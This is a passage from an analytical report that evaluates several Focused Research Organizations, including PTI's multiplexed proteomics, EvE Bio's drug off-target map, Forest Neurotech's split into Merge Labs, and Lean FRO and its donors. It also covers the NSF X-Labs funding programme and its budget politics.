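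PTI, which started in Watertown, Massachusetts, in 2023, is trying to fit more samples into each run. One way is to make more and better tags, such as the set that Specht, Yeh and colleagues present in *PSMtags improve peptide sequencing and throughput in sensitive proteomics*. Another, timePlex, staggers the samples in time so that several runs overlap. The two gains multiply, so nine tags and three staggered starts would put 27 samples in one run. If the run stayed the same length, the 100,000 cells would take less than six weeks. But the signals from different samples crowd together and are harder to tell apart, so PTI also writes software, including JMod, which models the overlapping signals jointly. According to Convergent Research's *Parallel Squared Technology Institute*, the software is open source, and PTI has also developed ways to isolate single neurons from human brain tissue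 for research on Alzheimer's disease.

Marblestone and Gamick put PTI's gain so far at more than 27-fold, with better quality. That figure refers to the number of samples analysed in parallel. PTI's goal is to make single-cell protein measurement "100x cheaper and more accurate", where the 100 refers to cost, so the two figures don't show that PTI is about a quarter of the way there. Marblestone blurred them in his 2025 interview with the Federation of American Scientists, where he called the result a 27-fold improvement in "cost-performance".

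Sharing a run cuts only the cost of machine time. Somebody still has to isolate each cell, extract its proteins and tag them. If machine time made up 80% of the cost of a sample, cutting that part 27-fold would make the whole measurement a little over four times cheaper, and no number of samples per run could make it more than five times cheaper. The true share may be higher, and PTI is also working on sample preparation. But publishing the full cost per cell, before and after, would measure progress towards the goal much better than the number of samples per run.

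### EvE Bio

A drug designed to act on one protein usually acts on others too. These off-target effects cause many side effects and occasionally reveal a new use for an old drug. Pharmaceutical companies test their own drug candidates for off-target effects but have little reason to publish the results or test everyone else's drugs. According to *Mapping off-target effects of small molecule drugs*, a complete map was too vague for industry to justify and too expensive for academia to prioritize, which is the kind of gap FROs are meant to fill.

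EvE calls its map the "pharmome". It tests each of the 1,397 compounds in its library, mostly drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, against every protein on its list. The proteins belong to three classes. Nuclear receptors switch genes on or off in response to hormones and similar molecules. G-protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs) sit in the cell's outer membrane and pass signals inwards. Protein kinases are enzymes that switch other proteins on or off. EvE's functional tests record whether a drug activates or blocks a receptor and at what dose, not only whether it binds. EvE also checks whether the drug harms the cells, because a dying cell can look like one with a blocked receptor.

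*Mapping the off-target effects of every FDA-approved drug*, an essay by an outside writer who had talked with EvE's chief executive, Bill Busa, puts the library at about 1,600 drugs, somewhat more than EvE's own figure. At the time of the essay, EvE had covered 56 GPCRs and 29 nuclear receptors, which makes almost 120,000 drug-receptor combinations for 1,397 compounds. The dataset now also includes kinases, and EvE adds proteins every other month.

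EvE Bio's *The Pharmome Map* describes the result as the largest public dataset of its kind. Its consistency may matter more than its size. Published measurements come from many laboratories with different methods, and papers mostly report drugs that had an effect. EvE measures every combination the same way and includes the inactive ones. Including them is useful for machine learning, because a model trained only on active combinations has no examples of drugs that had no effect.

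There is less evidence about who uses the data. The essay mentions interest from machine learning companies and says EvE itself found some possible new uses for existing drugs. DrugBank, a company that runs a drug database, sponsors EvE. In November 2025 Convergent shared a post from EvE saying that the data was "making its way into the world to drive real discoveries". None of this identifies a discovery that an outsider made with the data. EvE is well placed to learn of one, since anyone who wants the files must first accept its conditions and share contact details.

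The licence allows only non-commercial use, so academics get the data free, but a company would need separate permission to train a commercial model on it. This gives EvE something to sell when its philanthropic funding ends, though it also makes the data a little less public than "open" suggests.

### Forest Neurotech and Merge Labs

Functional ultrasound detects brain activity through blood flow, which increases around neurons that are working harder. A probe sends rapid ultrasound pulses into the brain, and a computer removes the echoes from still tissue, leaving a moving picture of the blood. In *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch*, Mineault (2026) thinks ultrasound could resolve details ten times finer than functional MRI, which relies on the same blood response. The equipment could also be smaller and cheaper because it needs no magnet.

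The method still can't distinguish individual neurons. Its resolution is about 100 microns, and a cube that wide would hold around 140 neurons at the density of a mouse brain. It is also slow, because the blood takes one to two seconds to respond, however fast the probe is. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, gives an interval of 200 to 500 milliseconds between images. Zhang also lists unanswered questions about the safety of long-term exposure and about how reliably software can interpret signals from a diseased brain. Ultrasound doesn't pass easily through the skull, and researchers have demonstrated the method during brain surgery and in a patient whose skull implant let sound through.

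Sumner Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded Forest in California in 2023 to build a small device that could image and stimulate the brain. Forest used ultrasound chips from Butterfly instead of designing its own. AuntMinnie's *Butterfly Network enters agreement with Forest Neurotech* reports a five-year deal in which Butterfly would receive $20 million for licences, chips, services and milestones, plus a payment for each unit sold if the device reached the market. Marblestone and Gamick say the partnership saved months of work, and they credit Forest with the first functional ultrasound images of a human brain made with this kind of chip. The University of Plymouth's *Next-generation brain-machine interface for whole-brain input/output* describes a British project with Forest that runs from 2025 to 2028 and has £6.5 million from ARIA.

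A Convergent press release on Business Wire promised that Forest would share its tools, research and discoveries with the wider scientific community. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, Norman began to think about a startup while at Forest, and the article's writer introduced him to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, around September 2024. In January 2026 Merge Labs announced $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others, about eight times the average funding of a Convergent FRO.

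OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) confirms that Norman and Aflalo are among Merge's co-founders, along with Altman in a personal capacity, but doesn't mention Forest. WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman's New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* calls Merge a spinoff of Forest and, citing a blog post from Forest's parent organization, reports that Forest would remain a non-profit and collaborate with the company. The financial terms, and which of Forest's patents or designs Merge may use, are not public.

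Merge also plans to use different technology from Forest's. Its founders want to put proteins into the brain that make neurons' activity visible to ultrasound, which would avoid waiting for the blood to respond. According to Core Memory, much of that technology came from the laboratory of another co-founder, Mikhail Shapiro, at the California Institute of Technology. Merge took two of Forest's three founders and its general approach, but possibly much less of its device.

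Forest became Arbor Neuroscience in September, according to Inside BCI's *Arbor Neuroscience CEO Philip Sabes tells Shanghai BCI symposium that prediction is* (2026). Its chief executive, Philip Sabes, was a founding scientist of Elon Musk's implant company Neuralink. He wants to use ultrasound data to predict how a patient will respond to brain stimulation, which doctors now mostly find out by trial and error. Inside BCI calls Arbor both a "company" and a renamed FRO, and doesn't make clear whether it is still a non-profit.

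### Cultivarium, [C]Worthy, Imprint and Dragonfly

Biologists do most of their work on a few microbes that grow easily in the laboratory. Cultivarium, which launched alongside E11 in 2021, has released software that uses a microbe's genome to predict what it needs to grow. It has also built an automated laboratory for getting DNA into unfamiliar species and a tool for recording the small details of technique that written protocols leave out.

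[C]Worthy works on carbon removal in the ocean. Adding alkaline material to seawater makes it absorb more carbon dioxide, but the treated water spreads out before anyone can measure the whole effect, so buyers of carbon credits have to rely on models. [C]Worthy has released open modeling software and a global atlas showing how efficient the method would be in different places. CarbonPlan, a climate data non-profit, helped package and distribute the models.

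Imprint aims to study the immune system's memory for clues to the causes of chronic disease. So far it has reported a statistical model of how B cells, which make antibodies, develop. The model helps researchers reconstruct the cells' family trees. Dragonfly is building a telescope to map very faint matter between galaxies, and had taken its first images with a prototype by late 2025. Convergent still listed all four organizations as FROs in April 2026.

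### The record of endings

No Convergent FRO is publicly known to have closed or merged with another organization. Marblestone said in late 2025 that a small number had turned into new non-profits, without naming them. CHI-FRO, which now operates through the Probabilistic Computing Foundation, seems to be one. He also expected the first major commercial spinouts soon, and Merge followed within weeks. The organization that produced Merge then changed its name and leadership.

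Convergent's portfolio didn't show which fixed terms had ended. The April 2026 list still showed CHI-FRO and Forest as ordinary FROs, though CHI-FRO had its new foundation by then and Merge was three months old. It also included E11 and Cultivarium, which were both close to five years old. In September, Keightley-Pugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of an FRO*, counted 12 organizations in the portfolio, as many as Convergent had ever launched.

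The lack of closures is a little surprising. Marblestone accepts that FROs are high-risk, high-reward projects in the usual sense, and Convergent's managers can abandon one early at a go/no-go point. Among a dozen such projects, a failure or two would be normal. Perhaps Convergent chose well or it is too early for failures to show. A failure may also have gone unnoticed because milestones can be moved.

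### Does a commercial exit keep the product public?

Keightley-Pugh, whose employer rents laboratory space to two British FROs, writes that FROs do not measure success by acquisition or commercial exit. But Convergent's leaders count spinouts among the results they hope for, and its advice to applicants allows licensing and startups where these serve the public best. Academics and non-profits must keep free research use.

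That rule covers only what the FRO invented, not what a spinoff later invents with the same people. It is also more useful for some products than for others. EvE's data and [C]Worthy's models are already on other people's computers, so a sale of either organization couldn't take them back. But the right to use a patent on a brain-imaging device doesn't supply the chip, the manufacturing or the engineers who know why the last version failed. If Forest's toolbox is never released in a form that other laboratories can build from, researchers will have a legal right they can't use.

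Still, a non-profit with a budget of $30 million could not have taken a medical device through large trials and into hospitals, so without investors the technology might have stayed a prototype. It is less clear whether Forest should have been an FRO at all, since Convergent advises that a project that can survive as a company should be one. Core Memory reports that Altman had been seeking a new kind of brain interface since at least early 2023, the year Forest started, which suggests that money was available. But he was introduced to Norman only in 2024, and he and his partners may have found ultrasound convincing partly because of what Forest had done by then with philanthropic money.

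AI alignment projects would face the same problem, since AI companies can pay far more than a non-profit. An open test suite or a library of proofs stays available even if its makers all leave for an AI company, unlike a monitoring system that only its own engineers can run.

### What an independent evaluation would need

Nobody outside Convergent seems to have published an evaluation of its FROs. Most of the results above come from the organizations themselves, or from Marblestone and Gamick, who founded Convergent. The outside accounts are mostly friendly articles written with the help of the people they describe. Journal review is slow to add independent scrutiny because, as Marblestone says, FROs rely heavily on preprints. Grants and investments are some evidence, since ARIA and Merge's backers risked their own money, but an investor in Merge is betting on future profits, not on benefits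 to other scientists.

Even Convergent's own evidence is mostly about output. Marblestone and Gamick's article lists nine organizations with their contributions and "proof of use", but only the entry for Lean names outside users. The other eight describe something the organization built, released or achieved. Evidence of use would include papers that rely on an FRO's tool but have no author from that FRO, or repeat orders from laboratories. For PTI, the best test would be for an unconnected laboratory to run 27 samples together and publish the accuracy and full cost.

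An evaluator would also need a comparison group, which could come from proposals that pass Convergent's review but find no donor. Three of the five teams in the ARIA residency had not become FROs by April 2026, though the same people had judged all five promising. If those three teams built much the same things with grants or venture capital, the FRO form would look less important. The groups are tiny and their fields are very different, so the comparison would produce careful case histories rather than a statistical result. Donors may also have picked the stronger teams, which would make the FRO form look more effective than it is.

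The hardest thing to estimate is what would have happened without the organization. Convergent's claim that nobody else would have produced these things is most plausible for EvE, since nobody had published such a map in decades of drug research. It is less clear for PTI, because researchers had already shown that three samples could share a run before PTI existed, and others might have raised the number more slowly. For PTI, the useful estimate is how many years it saved. A fair evaluation would also ask what the money might have produced elsewhere. At Rodriques and Marblestone's implied size for an academic grant, $30 million would pay for between four and twelve ordinary five-year projects.

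Evaluators would have to start before the organizations finish. Once a tool has spread, experts tend to think somebody would have made it anyway, and the teams that lost out have moved on to other work. Evaluators could ask specialists now when they expect protein measurement to become a hundred times cheaper, with and without PTI. This would cost very little and would give a later evaluation forecasts to check against.

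## NSF X-Labs: the model with government money

In 2020 Rodriques and Marblestone asked the US government for about $1 billion to start 16 FROs. Donors paid for most of the organizations that followed, and no federal agency announced a programme on that scale until May 2026, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) promised $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs. NSF describes X-Labs as independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs who receive money as they reach agreed milestones. An X-Lab can be much larger than an FRO, and NSF wants it to produce technology that private investors will develop further.

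### From a think tank's proposal to a federal programme

By May 2025 Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress (IFP), had proposed 20 X-Labs in rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*. Each would receive $10–50 million a year for seven years from the existing budgets of NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. These agencies already gave large grants to research centres, but Watney argued that the grants mostly paid groups of professors to continue their own work and required applicants to specify every project in advance.

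He suggested four kinds of award. X01 would support open-ended basic science at institutes like Janelia. X02 would pay FRO-style teams to remove a specific bottleneck, and X03 would go to organizations that find and launch other people's projects, as Convergent does. An X04 grant of $1–3 million would let a new team spend two years planning. At most 70% of labs could win a second term, which would leave room for newcomers. In August 2025 IFP raised the proposed number of labs to 25 and linked the proposal to AI for science, which needs engineers, computing and datasets that a standard biomedical grant of about $600,000 a year can't cover.

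NSF announced its own version, Tech Labs, on 12 December 2025. The Wall Street Journal published an op-ed with IFP's recommendations the same day, according to Heterodox STEM's *The Institute for Progress and Science*, a blog post critical of the think tank's influence. APS News' *NSF to issue large, 'flexible' grants to nontraditional teams* (2026) reports terms of $10–50 million a year for at least four years. NSF planned to pick about three topics, fund two to four teams on each for nine months, then continue with one or two. It sought public comments, changed the name to X-Labs and opened the programme in May.

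NSF kept IFP's range of award sizes, the planning stage and the independence from universities. It left out the open-ended institutes and the organizations that fund others, so every X-Lab is closest to Watney's X02, the type modelled on FROs. Watney told APS News that he would love to see the same approach applied to more basic research. Adam Russell, who runs the programme, has followed the idea since the early discussions of FROs. He told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that he had wondered why agencies didn't "bet on teams rather than bet on projects". NSF is funding both a team and a project, because each team has to name the technology it will build.

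### How the money reaches a lab

NSF pays X-Labs through "other transaction" agreements, which are legally neither ordinary government purchases nor grants. NSF's standard grant conditions don't apply, so the agency can negotiate terms with each team. A team first sends an eight-page proposal, and NSF invites the best applicants to give a presentation. Federal and outside experts comment on these individually, NSF staff rank the teams, and a contracting official makes the final choice.

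The solicitation that NSF issued in May divides the work into phases:

- Phase 0 lasts 9 to 12 months and pays up to $1.5 million. The team writes its plans for governance, intellectual property and technical milestones, along with a small, a medium and a large budget for the next stage.
- In the last quarter of Phase 0, NSF reviews the results, meets each team in person or online, and makes a go/no-go decision.
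- Phase 1 lasts 24 to 36 months and pays up to $50 million a year. Senior staff must work for the lab full-time.
- After another go/no-go decision, NSF may renew the contract for a Phase 2 of variable length, and in some cases a Phase 3.

In Phase 1, NSF pays each lab for quarterly reports and for technical milestones. The report payments are regular, but NSF does not intend them to cover all the salaries of a large lab. Most of the money is for milestones, which have measurable criteria, and NSF pays for each one only after it accepts evidence that the lab has reached it.

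Convergent tried fixed, measurable milestones and concluded that nobody could forecast the right ones years ahead. NSF has tried to avoid this problem by letting teams renegotiate milestones, and it expects even good teams to miss some of the riskier ones. But tying payments to milestones gives a young organization with salaries to pay a strong reason to propose targets it already knows it can reach. NSF's reviewers will have to watch for this when they approve each plan.

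The $1.5 billion budget would pay for only ten labs at the cap of $50 million a year for three years. At $10 million a year, the figure commonly given as the lower end, it would pay for 50. Phase 0 would use little of the budget, since 20 teams at the full $1.5 million would cost $30 million in total. Renewals matter much more, because ten labs at the cap would use up the whole budget in Phase 1 and leave nothing for Phase 2. NSF will therefore have to give most labs far less than $50 million a year or support only a handful.

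### Five topics and no announced awards

Teams can't propose any subject they like. Each proposal has to fit a topic that NSF has chosen, and there were five by December 2026:

- Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging (May)
- Quantum Systems: Interconnects and Integrated Photonics (May), on moving quantum information between devices
- Super Intelligence for Physical Systems (September), which NSF first announced as "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems"
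- From Sequence to Function (announced in September, opened in October)
- Computation at the Limit of Physics (announced in September, opened in November)

None of these topics is about AI alignment or formal verification. NSF asked for suggestions for further topics in September, so supporters of either field could still make a case for it.

The schedule has slipped. NSF first expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026. By the summer it was planning to start Phase 0 in December, according to R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. In early December NSF's programme page listed topics and webinars but no awards. If the first teams start in December 2026, they will reach Phase 1 between September and December 2027 and finish it between late 2029 and the end of 2030.

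### How an X-Lab differs from an FRO

The most obvious difference is budget. The largest FROs have about $50 million over their whole lives, and an X-Lab could receive that every year. At $300,000 per person-year, which a mid-range FRO can afford, $50 million would employ more than 160 people. Much of the money may go to equipment instead, although an NSF official said the budget wasn't high enough to build a new chip factory. The nearly $400 million that Convergent has raised for all its organizations would fund fewer than three X-Labs at maximum funding.

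X-Labs also differ from FROs in what they are meant to produce. FROs are meant for public goods, and many finish by releasing open data or free software. NSF wants "platform technologies" that other people can build whole industries on, and gives the internet, DNA sequencing and light-emitting diodes as examples. The labs should develop these to the point where private investors are ready to pay for the next stage. NSF expects results beyond papers and datasets, and it excludes proposals that mainly build testbeds or data centres, as well as technologies that already attract substantial venture capital.

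EvE Bio would struggle to meet these terms because its main product is a dataset. So would [C]Worthy's atlas of ocean carbon removal. Yet Daniel Correa, chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists, cites both in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026), among three FRO breakthroughs that he says justify X-Labs. The third is PTI's 27-fold gain in samples per run, which he describes as a cut in cost. The record of FROs therefore supports X-Labs less directly than Correa implies.

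The gap is narrower in some topics. A lab that builds a better microscope could fit both models, and Correa points out that the instruments topic will directly help basic science. NSF also requires each team to explain how it will make its technology widely accessible. But NSF has no fixed rule like Convergent's on free research use, and its staff told applicants that the agency would settle intellectual property terms case by case.

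X-Labs must also be more independent of any parent. NSF's original "autonomy factor test" required a lab to control its own spending, hiring, research direction and intellectual property, and to make decisions "in days not weeks". Any board had to be separate from that of a parent institution. A university could host a team during Phase 0, but the team had to separate from it by Phase 1. A Convergent FRO might also have failed the board rule, since Convergent sits on the boards of the organizations it launches. In June NSF softened the test into an "assessment" without bright-line rules, which should leave room for such cases but makes the outcome harder for applicants to predict.

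### Is government the right funder?

MIT economist Pierre Azoulay questioned in a 2026 *Science* essay whether government funding is the right way to scale up independent labs. Correa, who calls the essay a careful case, replied in July that federal agencies have often adopted models that philanthropists tested first. He cited Azoulay's own research on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that gives outstanding biologists long-term support instead of paying for particular projects. Azoulay found that this approach played a significant role in producing novel research, and the National Institutes of Health later added similar awards.

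Correa's other precedent is the Allen Institute for Brain Science, which Paul Allen founded in 2003 with $100 million. Its team mapped where genes are active in the mouse brain, and a large federal programme later relied on that map.

Neither case fully removes the doubt. The National Institutes of Health copied a way of choosing scientists, which is easier than overseeing a new organization with its own staff and building. In the Allen case, the government used what a private institute had made but did not copy how the institute was organized. X-Labs would be the first federal programme to copy the organizational form, and the evidence that FROs work still comes mostly from the people who run them.

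Seemay Chou, a co-founder of the Astera Institute and Arcadia Science, supports new institutions but doesn't think government should take the first step in experiments of this kind. In *Experimenting with Science and Structure in Government* (Correa, 2026), she says government has to think about lasting infrastructure, and she would leave the early risks to philanthropy or public-private partnerships. Correa replies that philanthropy has already taken those risks for FROs. That is fair for teams of 20 people with $30 million, but nobody has tried the model at $50 million a year with government milestones.

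Watney makes a better argument for going ahead, which is that the programme could produce evidence. He told APS News that it's "not a true experiment unless there's some way for the thing to fail", and he thought NSF was willing to compare the labs' results with those of ordinary grants. In October NSF announced an Office of Metascience to study new ways of reviewing and funding research. It could start by following the teams that complete Phase 0 and don't advance. If they achieved as much elsewhere as the teams that advanced, the large awards would look less necessary.

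### Whose money is it?

Many scientists fear that X-Labs will cost them their grants. Managers in one unit of NSF's mathematics and physical sciences directorate learned from a memo of 18 June that their budget for the year was $78 million, or 30%, below the previous year's $260 million. The biology directorate lost $200 million. Unnamed sources told *Science* they suspected NSF was freeing money for X-Labs, which had no funding in the 2026 budget (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF cuts hundreds of science program budgets by up to 30%*). NSF had also made only about half as many awards as by the same point a year earlier, although van Deelen notes that its total budget had fallen by just 3%.

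Correa calls the suspicion inaccurate. He says X-Labs uses the budget of NSF's technology directorate, which Congress created in 2022 partly to try new kinds of funding, and amounts to about 2% of NSF's research spending. That is about right, since $1.5 billion over ten years is $150 million a year and NSF's total budget for 2026 was about $8.75 billion. The share would be higher at times. Ten labs running at the cap together would cost $500 million a year, or nearly 6%.

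X-Labs alone can't explain the known cuts, unless NSF has been setting aside money for later years. Those two cuts total $278 million, and the programme's first year involves only Phase 0 contracts. Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026) reports that NSF is withholding $1 billion of its budget for a special White House project, which is two thirds of what X-Labs is due to spend in a decade. In August, NSF also announced a separate $1.5 billion for foundational research, so X-Labs was not the only new programme it had to fund.

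Correa's reply doesn't rule out X-Labs taking money from other directorates. Within limits set by Congress, NSF decides how much each directorate receives, so even if X-Labs drew only on the technology directorate's budget, NSF could increase that budget by cutting the others. The 2026 spending totals for each directorate would show whether it did. Congress had barred NSF from cutting any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level, according to Physics Today's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*, and to one critic the June cuts appeared to break that rule.

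Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called X-Labs a "terrible idea" in Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’*. He thinks the Trump administration wants to cut as much basic research as it can and put the money into an experimental programme. X-Labs' funding is too small to show a transfer on that scale, but the administration's wider plans partly support his view. Its 2027 budget request would reduce the number of NSF research grants from 5,800 to 2,100. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the technology directorate would lose 43% of its budget, while engineering would lose 75% and biology 72%. Correa defends X-Labs as a small addition to a varied portfolio, but if Congress accepted the request, the labs would make up more than 4% of a much smaller portfolio.

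### Political control

X-Labs began while NSF had little independent oversight. NSF's director resigned in April 2025, and a year later the administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the agency's budget and reviews its major projects. Democrats in Congress asked who would now approve large expenditures, according to the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026). The White House cited a 2021 Supreme Court ruling to justify the dismissals and said it would work with Congress on a new law for the board. In September an official was still performing the director's duties, and the president's nominee, the investor Jim O'Neill, had drawn objections over his lack of research experience.

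The programme also fits a political argument about universities. The White House's *A New Golden Age* puts the individual scientist ahead of "legacy institutions" and calls for federal support for new mission-driven research organizations.

NSF's autonomy rules protect a lab from a university but do little to protect it from NSF, which chooses the topics, accepts or rejects the evidence for each payment, approves changes to senior staff and decides on renewal. A professor whose grant ends still has a salary and a laboratory, but an X-Lab whose contract ends may have to close. NSF also bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from senior posts at an X-Lab, even if they hold another citizenship.

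Correa accepts that the labs need public oversight, but he wants it to be light and to focus on results, so that people can see what NSF funded and what came of it. He thinks milestone payments are an encouraging start. Oversight of this kind would expose a lab that wasted its money. It would do less to show whether officials had favoured a team for political reasons, because that could happen before there were any results to publish. Publishing the selection criteria and reviewers' rankings would help more. When proposals for the quantum topic were almost due in July, NSF had not yet written the criteria for choosing which teams go on to Phase 1. It plans to give teams those criteria by the start of Phase 0.

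## Lean FRO: a proof assistant as a public good

Lean FRO has more visible outside users than any of Convergent's other organizations. It has developed the proof assistant Lean since July 2023. Volunteers have used Lean to build a library covering much of the standard mathematics curriculum, Amazon uses it to verify software, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published proofs in it. But Lean was ten years old when the organization began and already had a devoted following, so some of this success would have come without it.

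### What Lean does

Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces Lean with the theorem that two equals two. The proof in words is that both sides are the same number. In Lean it looks like this:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem `two_eq_two` and states it. The proof, which comes after `by`, is a single instruction, `rfl` (short for "reflexivity"), which makes Lean check that the two sides are the same. If the statement were `2 = 3`, Lean would reject the proof.

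A user who hasn't found a proof yet can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will accept the theorem provisionally. Mathematicians use this to divide up large projects. One person outlines a long proof with a `sorry` at each gap, and others, who may never have met, fill the gaps.

Instructions like `rfl` are called tactics, and some do much more work. The factorial of a number n, written n!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and 0! is 1. To prove that a factorial is always positive, a mathematician would point out that 0! is positive, and that multiplying a positive n! by n + 1 gives another positive number. The homepage of Lean has the same proof in code:

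```
theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < n ! := by
  intro n; induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

`intro n` picks an arbitrary number, `induction n` splits the problem into the two cases, and `grind` finishes both. Lean FRO wrote `grind`, which searches for a proof automatically. A mistake in `grind` shouldn't make Lean accept a false theorem, because a small program called the kernel checks every finished proof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that users have to trust only the kernel.

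The kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what its writer intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The two-line version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. A more dangerous error is a statement that is true but weaker than the one in the paper being formalized, since Lean would accept a proof of it.

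### Mathlib

A proof about prime numbers needs definitions of a prime, of division and perhaps of a limit, along with hundreds of earlier results. Mathlib, which volunteers started in 2017, is a shared library of such definitions and results. By July 2026 it held 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems from 772 contributors, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026).

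Human reviewers read each contribution to check that it states what it should and to judge the quality of the proof. This makes review slow, but it keeps the library consistent enough for a geometer to use an algebraist's work without rewriting it. Each addition reduces the work needed for the next project, and anyone who chose a different proof assistant would have to do without the library. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar library for computer science, calls Mathlib a key reason for Lean's popularity among mathematicians.

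### Why nobody was paying for the rest

De Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* describes the early version as a bug-catching tool with no real audience. By 2015 it had a few users, including Jeremy Avigad, a Carnegie Mellon professor. Avigad's visiting master's student, Sebastian Ullrich, began writing code for it, and for the next several years he and de Moura were its only developers, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

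Mathlib's volunteers contributed mathematics, but they relied on two researchers to develop Lean itself. The two started Lean 4, the current version, in 2018 and published a paper describing it in 2021. By then Lean mostly needed improvements too small to publish as research. Lean FRO's first roadmap lists confusing messages, slow builds, a thin manual, bugs in the editor plug-in and the lack of a proper registry for other people's packages.

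Sales wouldn't have paid for it either. Lean is free and open source, and much of its value came from mathematicians who were building Mathlib without pay. A licence fee would have driven some of them away. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that Lean had been a research project until the community grew and began to expect a higher-quality product. He said of the FRO's funding, "Without this money, it would be impossible to run."

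### The organization and its donors

Convergent Research approached de Moura and Ullrich in the autumn of 2021, and the two founded Lean FRO in July 2023, the same year Ullrich defended his doctoral thesis on Lean 4. Lean FRO is part of Convergent but has its own board and a strategic advisory board. Its five-year mission is to make Lean faster, easier to use and better documented, and to automate more of proof writing. By August 2028 it must be able to support itself and reach the ".org" ending in Convergent's scheme by becoming the Lean Foundation, modeled on the foundations that support Linux and Rust.

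Lean FRO hired 11 people in its first year and later grew to 19. Its review of that year reports that monthly active users rose by 49%, courses by 89% and packages by 372%. The team had planned to track the ratio of a Lean proof's length to that of the same proof in prose, which is often above 20, but couldn't calculate it reliably. The review also reports that the reference manual was unfinished and that the team had been slow to deal with new users' problems.

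Lean FRO's first donors were Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the philanthropist Richard Merkin and Founders Pledge. Simons Foundation International gave $5 million. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million, split equally between Lean FRO and Mathlib, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*.

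Lean FRO received $5 million to make Lean easier to use, especially for documents that mix ordinary mathematical prose with checked code. In *The State of Lean*, de Moura (2026) says the money pays for a principal engineer and four senior engineers for three years. That comes to about $333,000 per person-year, close to the $300,000 that a mid-range FRO can afford.

The other $5 million went to a new Mathlib Initiative at Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit led by Tom Kalil, who had helped Marblestone develop the FRO idea. The initiative aims to professionalize the library and help it grow. It is separate from the Lean FRO, so the organization that builds Lean doesn't also control the largest library written in it. The two work closely together, and even people in the community confused them at first.

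Two companies followed with support in 2026. In February Harmonic, a startup whose AI model Aristotle uses Lean to check its answers, gave $300,000, enough to employ about one engineer for a year (Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*). In July Amazon announced long-term support that it called the largest single donation in the FRO's history. Amazon did not publish the amount, which presumably exceeds the $5 million that Simons and Gerko each gave. XTX Markets promised further support in September.

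At $300,000 per person-year, 19 people cost $5.7 million a year. The known sums from Simons, Gerko and Harmonic total $10.3 million, which would pay for less than two of the five years, so Amazon's gift probably matters a great deal.

### Amazon's influence

De Moura, Lean FRO's chief architect, has the most say over Lean's design. He also works in the cloud division of Amazon, which is probably Lean FRO's largest donor. He was a senior principal applied scientist there and had become a vice president by October 2026.

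Amazon uses Lean to verify products it sells, including a system that limits what customers' AI agents may do. It says it wants Lean to stay outside the company because customers, auditors and regulators will trust those proofs more if they can inspect the tools themselves, and because Amazon benefits when outsiders add libraries. De Moura told Computer Weekly, in *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*, that an independent non-profit ensures that the community of contributors keeps growing.

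This is a good argument about the kernel. Lean's code is public, and anyone can export a proof and check it with an independently written program, so Amazon would find it very hard to make Lean accept something false without being caught. But it doesn't address who decides what the team works on next. A mathematician who wants faster algebra and a company that wants to verify its databases compete for the time of the same 19 people, and outsiders can't see how the choice is made.

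There is little sign so far that Amazon's gift changed Lean FRO's plans. Software verification has been part of its mission since 2023, and its roadmap from before the gift already emphasized it. But that isn't strong evidence of independence, because de Moura already worked at Amazon before the gift. The September 2026 roadmap gives requests from "customers" as one reason to build tools for AI agents, an odd term for a non-profit to use when its product is free. Lean FRO could address most of the concern about Amazon's influence by publishing the size and conditions of the gift, and a rule for decisions in which its chief architect's employer has an interest.

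The question will become more pressing in 2028, when a foundation with the present staff would have to raise nearly $6 million a year, most obviously from companies that depend on Lean. If several rival companies each paid a share, the foundation could refuse a request from any one of them, but if Amazon paid for most of it, the foundation might not be independent in practice.

### What the roadmaps promised

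Lean FRO's third-year roadmap covered August 2025 to July 2026. Several of its most specific promises reappear in the next roadmap, which started in September 2026.

| Promised by July 2026 | Plan from September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A release candidate for version 1.0 of the standard library, with every basic module specified and verified | Move the basic modules "close to stabilization" by February 2027 |
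| A code formatter inside the VS Code editor | Ship the formatter |
| Compiler support for stack allocation and ownership annotations, which make programs faster | Design the compiler changes in 2026 and start writing them in early 2027 |
| A new notation for writing programs together with their proofs | Complete the notation |
| Sample links to C, Rust and Python | Expand a Python link that exists but does little so far, then add other languages |

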